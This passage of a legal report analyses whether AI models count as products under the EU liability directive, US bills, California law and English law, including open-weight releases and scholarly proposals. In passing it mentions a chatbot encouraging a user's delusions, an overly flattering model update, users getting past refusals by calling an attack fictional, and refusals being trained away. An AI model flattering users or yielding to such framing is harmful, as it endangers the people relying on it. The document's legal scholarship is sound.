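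## Laws and scholarly proposals that classify AI software

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway had to decide for herself whether a chatbot was a product, but legislatures can answer that question directly. The European Union now classifies hosted models as products, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same. English law probably still doesn't treat software supplied without a physical object as a product. Scholars disagree about whether one classification suits every kind of AI.

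### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law, under which lawyers had argued for decades about whether software was a product. The new directive defines a product as any movable item and lists software among the examples. Its preamble adds that software is a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", including when people use it through the cloud or pay for it as a service, and that AI developers count as manufacturers. The preamble is not binding in the way the directive's articles are, but European courts use preambles to interpret articles. A developer would therefore be unlikely to persuade a court that its chatbot is only a service.

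The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) originally gave the date as 9 December, which left a one-day gap that a correction in May 2026 closed.) Older products stay under the 1985 law unless somebody substantially modifies them, in which case they count as new. Where product-safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and also creates or increases a danger. Letting an old chatbot make payments from a user's bank account might qualify. But a developer that had predicted the change in its risk assessment could argue that the old law still applied.

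A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, the court considers how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the notices that helped OpenAI in the *Walters* defamation case would help a developer less here.

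The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can demand relevant evidence from the developer, and if the developer doesn't hand it over, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect when the claimant has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, so she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. American plaintiffs already get wide access to the other side's documents if their suit survives a motion to dismiss, but such access would be a large change in much of Europe.

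One defence is relevant to whether developers should monitor their users. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew. A developer would therefore gain nothing by avoiding testing its model, whereas its ignorance could protect it under American rules on aiding and abetting.

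### Whether an answer is information

Information is not a product under the directive. The preamble excludes the content of e-books and media files, and also "mere source code". Developers will probably rely on this exclusion when the harm comes from what a chatbot wrote.

In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held under the EU's old product liability law that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction.

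A chatbot's software produces the advice, though, whereas a newspaper prints advice that a person wrote. The preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. A claimant would therefore challenge the model's behaviour, as Garcia's lawyers did in Florida, and would face the same difficulty if the harm came from a single accurate answer. An agent that deletes someone's photographs does more than inform, so the exclusion should not protect its developer.

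### Crimes committed by users

Article 13 limits a developer's ability to avoid liability by blaming a user who commits a crime. If a defect and a third person's act together cause the damage, the developer remains fully liable to the victim. In the European Parliament and Council's example, a hacker exploits a security flaw, and the manufacturer must compensate the victim in full even though the hacker is far more to blame.

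However, Article 13 applies only after the victim has proved a defect, and parts of the preamble favour developers on that point. One passage ties reasonably foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which excludes planning a murder. That passage explains a presumption about obvious malfunctions, so a court need not extend it to every case. Another passage extends reasonably foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or children's behaviour. On this reading, a chatbot is not defective because it helps a murderer, just as a kitchen knife is not defective because it is sharp.

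The hacker example supports the victim, because hacking is also a crime, and a product can evidently be defective because it fails to withstand criminals. But a hacker attacks the product itself, while a gunman who asks a chatbot about crowds is using it in the ordinary way. The victim's argument is strongest when the user had to defeat a safeguard. If a model refuses to help plan an attack until the user says the attack is fictional, that weakness resembles a security flaw, and the public may be entitled to expect a stronger safeguard. The argument is much weaker if the model supplied only information found in the gun's manual.

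### Updates after release

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product reached the market. The directive withdraws this defence for software, updates and related services that are still within the manufacturer's control. The developer of a hosted model keeps that control while it runs the model. If a change like OpenAI's overly supportive GPT-4o update made a chatbot defective under the directive, its developer could not avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

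A developer also loses the defence if a product becomes dangerous because it lacks an update that the developer could have supplied. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates. A better new version also does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. If it did, each improvement to a model's safeguards would count as evidence against the developer.

### Financial losses and late national laws

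The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a pensioner who sends her savings to a fake bank could not use it against the developer whose model wrote the scam email. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for businesses that sell an AI agent under their own brand. They are liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only causes financial loss.

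Fraud victims must therefore rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made fault-based claims easier, partly by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly lets regulators supervise and fine companies, which does not compensate people who have lost money.

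Even for physical injuries, the new rules depend on each member state passing its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed the 27 states in late summer and found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. The Austrian parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December.

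The delay affects victims because a person cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company until the state has written it into national law. A Spanish victim could ask the court to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed, or sue the Spanish state for being late. The national laws should be nearly identical once all are in place, because the directive forbids states to be stricter or more lenient except on a few points. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and that Finland and Sweden have drafted tests that may make it easier to presume a defect.

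### American bills and statutes

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The bill treats AI systems as products, and defines AI systems as software and similar tools that can make or support predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. The definition doesn't depend on whether the user downloads the software, so it would include a hosted chatbot.

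Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or supplying a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability for broken promises would make advertising directly relevant. For a design claim, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill's list of harms is longer than the European one and includes financial loss, so a fraud victim could at least bring a claim.

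The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Durbin, who is retiring, will not be able to reintroduce it. If it passed, developers could still argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers.

California's AB 316 is much narrower. It stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm, but does not classify AI as a product or a service. The statute has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still blame other people. In a suit like the one over Suzanne Adams's death, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that ChatGPT acted autonomously when it encouraged her son's delusions, but it could still argue that his illness caused the killing.

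AB 316 will probably matter most when an agent does something nobody asked for. When a user has asked for help with a crime, the developer can better defend itself by blaming the user, and the statute does not limit that defence.

### English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026. According to the draft, an AI system is not a legal person, so liability has to fall on people and companies under existing rules, chiefly negligence. Strict liability has a smaller role than in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, which covers a robot with AI inside it but probably not a chatbot on a website. However, CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* explains that Northern Ireland must implement the new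 European directive, so someone injured there may be able to bring a product claim that is unavailable in England.

English negligence law has much the same default rule as American law on misuse by others. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, vandals set fire to a disused cinema and the flames damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable because it had not known that people were breaking in and starting fires. The default rule has exceptions for defendants who had control over the wrongdoer, took responsibility for protecting the victim, or created a danger that others might set off. Someone harmed by a chatbot user would probably rely on the last exception.

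English law makes it harder to hold someone liable for helping with another person's wrong than section 876(b) of the American Restatement does. The defendant must have procured the wrong or joined in a common design to commit it. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), record companies sued the maker of a twin-deck cassette recorder. Amstrad had advertised how easily the machine copied tapes, with a small note that some copying needed permission. Amstrad won because each buyer decided what to copy and it had no common design with any of them. A developer that knowingly kept serving a fraudster might therefore not be liable as an accomplice in England, though it could still face a negligence claim if the court found that it owed the victim a duty.

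### Releasing a model's weights

Whether the European directive covers downloadable weights depends on why the developer released them. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging nothing is not enough to qualify, because the directive also covers products that a business supplies for free. Januschewsky, a small-business owner about to release his own app, suspects that the business context matters more than the price, but he isn't certain.

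This reading is probably right for a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Many open-weight licences also forbid particular uses, so they do not fit the preamble's description of software that anyone may freely use, modify and share. The exclusion for "mere source code" gives developers little help, because weights are numbers produced by training that a computer runs as part of a working program.

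The exemption produces different results as a model passes from one party to another. The examples below apply the directive's text, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| What happens | The model's original developer | The person who used or changed the model |
|---|---|---|
| A university publishes weights for research, and a company builds them into a paid app | Exempt | The company is liable for defects in the app, including those that came from the model |
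| A company gives away weights to promote its cloud service, and another company builds them into an app | Liable if the model was defective and made the app defective | Also liable, and the victim can claim the whole sum from either |
| A start-up trains away the model's refusals and sells the result | Can argue that the defect came later and was outside its control | Treated as the manufacturer |
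| A hobbyist does the same and posts the result free | Has the same argument | Exempt |

In the last case, the victim may have no product claim. She could argue that the original model was defective from the start because anyone could easily remove its safeguards. This argument is reasonable if the developer knew that, but it would make almost every open-weight model defective, since no developer has found a reliable way to prevent the removal of safeguards. A court might hesitate to accept it because the directive is also meant to protect open-source research.

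Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that open-source AI should get no special treatment. He traces the idea of exempting it from liability to charitable immunity, an old doctrine under which an injured patient could not sue a charitable hospital for negligence. American courts have largely abandoned the doctrine. Judge Rutledge wrote one of the leading opinions against it in 1942, a year before he wrote the *Direct Sales* decision about morphine. Choi argues that doing good for the public does not excuse anyone from taking care, whether they donate software or medicine.

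Choi and the directive conflict less than they seem to. Choi defends a duty of due care, which is a negligence standard, while the directive exempts open-source developers only from liability without fault, so victims keep whatever negligence claims national law gives them. Because reasonable care depends on the danger, Choi's duty would require very little of a student who publishes a small, weak model. This answers the more serious worry that such a student cannot insure against everything strangers may do with the model.

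A large company releasing a powerful model would have to do more. It cannot recall the weights after release, so it should test beforehand what the model can do with its refusals removed, since a criminal would use that version. It could also offer the model as a hosted service first and watch how people misuse it. Negligence would cover the theft of weights that a company never released, which product liability misses. The directive exempts the company because it did not place the model on the market, but a victim could still sue it for poor security.

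The need to prove causation would limit all these claims. A fraudster who wants a convincing email can choose from many models, so the release of any one of them makes little difference to him. The victim of a computer worm would have a better case if the model used to write it was the only freely available one that could produce a working worm.

### Different rules for different harms

The laws above mostly classify software as a whole. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service, or giving all of it immunity like that of Section 230 will usually prove unworkable. They would have negligence govern some uses and harms, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation govern others. They also think people exaggerate the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system. A court can ask whether a company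 behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the system reached its decision.

This is right about negligence and design claims, and it explains why plaintiffs suing chatbot companies prefer them. It does not help with aiding and abetting claims, which depend on what people at the company knew. Varying the rules by use also suits a self-driving car or a diagnostic tool better than a general chatbot. The same chatbot model may give medical advice and draft a fraudulent email, and the developer has to choose its safeguards without knowing which rule will apply. Varying them by type of harm is easier, because by the time of the suit everyone knows whether the victim lost money or was physically injured.

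Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), classifies AI by the type of harm it causes. For physical injuries he proposes enterprise liability, under which the companies that make and deploy an AI system pay for every injury arising from its use, even if they were not careless and the system was not defective. Congress would set up a scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which officials instead of juries decide claims and payments follow fixed scales. Victims would lose their right to sue under state law.

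Logue's argument depends on three conditions. The company must be able to reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else, and must respond to having to pay for it. Consumers must be hard to deter, which he thinks they are, partly because health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products. The remaining risk must be insurable, meaning that accidents happen separately and not all at once. Financial advice fails the last condition because a market crash hits everyone together, so he would leave that field to existing duties.

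These conditions fit accidents much better than crimes. A gunman's victims never chose to use the chatbot, so arguments about deterring consumers hardly apply to them. A gun seller or the police might also be able to prevent a shooting at lower cost than the developer. A computer worm that damaged thousands of hospitals at once would be hard to insure. Someone would also have to decide whether a shooting "arises" from a chatbot that told the killer when a building was busy, which is the same dispute over causation that courts face now.

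Fraud also fits poorly within Logue's exclusion of financial AI, which is based on advisers' inability to control the market. A scam that empties one person's account has nothing to do with market risk, and an insurer could price it much as banks already price card fraud.

The American Law Institute may eventually influence judges more than any single scholar. In 1965 it published section 402A, the strict liability rule that Conway applied, and most states soon adopted some version of it. In 2024 the Institute began a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, led by the law professor Mark Geistfeld. The Institute writes Principles mainly for legislatures and agencies, but also for courts in fields too new to have settled law. The project is still being drafted, and no draft represents the Institute's position until its Council and members approve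 it.

### The case against treating AI as a product

Critics object that product liability law developed for products with a known purpose. A judge can ask whether a ladder is safe to climb, but a general model has no comparable purpose, and the same answer could help a nurse or a poisoner. Supporters reply that many ordinary products, including cars and household chemicals, also have open-ended uses, and that courts can assess a product's particular features, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did with social media. That approach leaves open how courts should judge a chatbot's answers.

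Nobody has settled how to test whether an AI model could have had a safer design, either. In many states, a plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design. Someone injured by a saw can propose a guard, state its price and show that it would have prevented the injury. After a harmful conversation with a model, it is easy to design a filter that would have blocked that conversation, but harder to establish how the filter would affect other users.

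Suppose a model receives a million innocent requests and 100 dangerous ones. The existing version refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. A stricter version refuses 95 of the dangerous requests and 2 per cent of the innocent ones, so it stops five more dangerous requests and refuses 10,000 more innocent ones. The value of the change depends on what those five requests would have led to and what the people behind the 10,000 wanted. A jury that has heard only from one victim's family is poorly placed to weigh the two.

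Supporters can fairly reply that this kind of evidence is easier to collect for software than for cars. An expert can replay the same conversation thousands of times, try it on a competitor's model or an earlier version of the developer's, and measure how often each refuses harmless questions. A court could require the plaintiff to show that her alternative performs acceptably on a broad sample of requests as well as on the one that hurt her. That would answer much of the objection, provided the developer has to disclose its test results.

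The most serious concern is that strict liability would discourage useful speech. A developer would pay for the harm that its model's answers cause but receive only a small part of the good they do, which encourages it to make the model refuse too many requests. A federal appeals court had a similar worry about books in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten a poisonous mushroom and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher liable, fearing that the threat of such suits would inhibit people who want to share ideas.

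Supporters' best reply comes from the same opinion. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. People use a chatbot much like a book when they ask it to explain a political theory, and as a tool when they ask it to work out a drug dose. Liability for its use as a tool would leave most of what people read and discuss with a chatbot unaffected, but would not settle cases in which the tool worked correctly and the user meant to kill.
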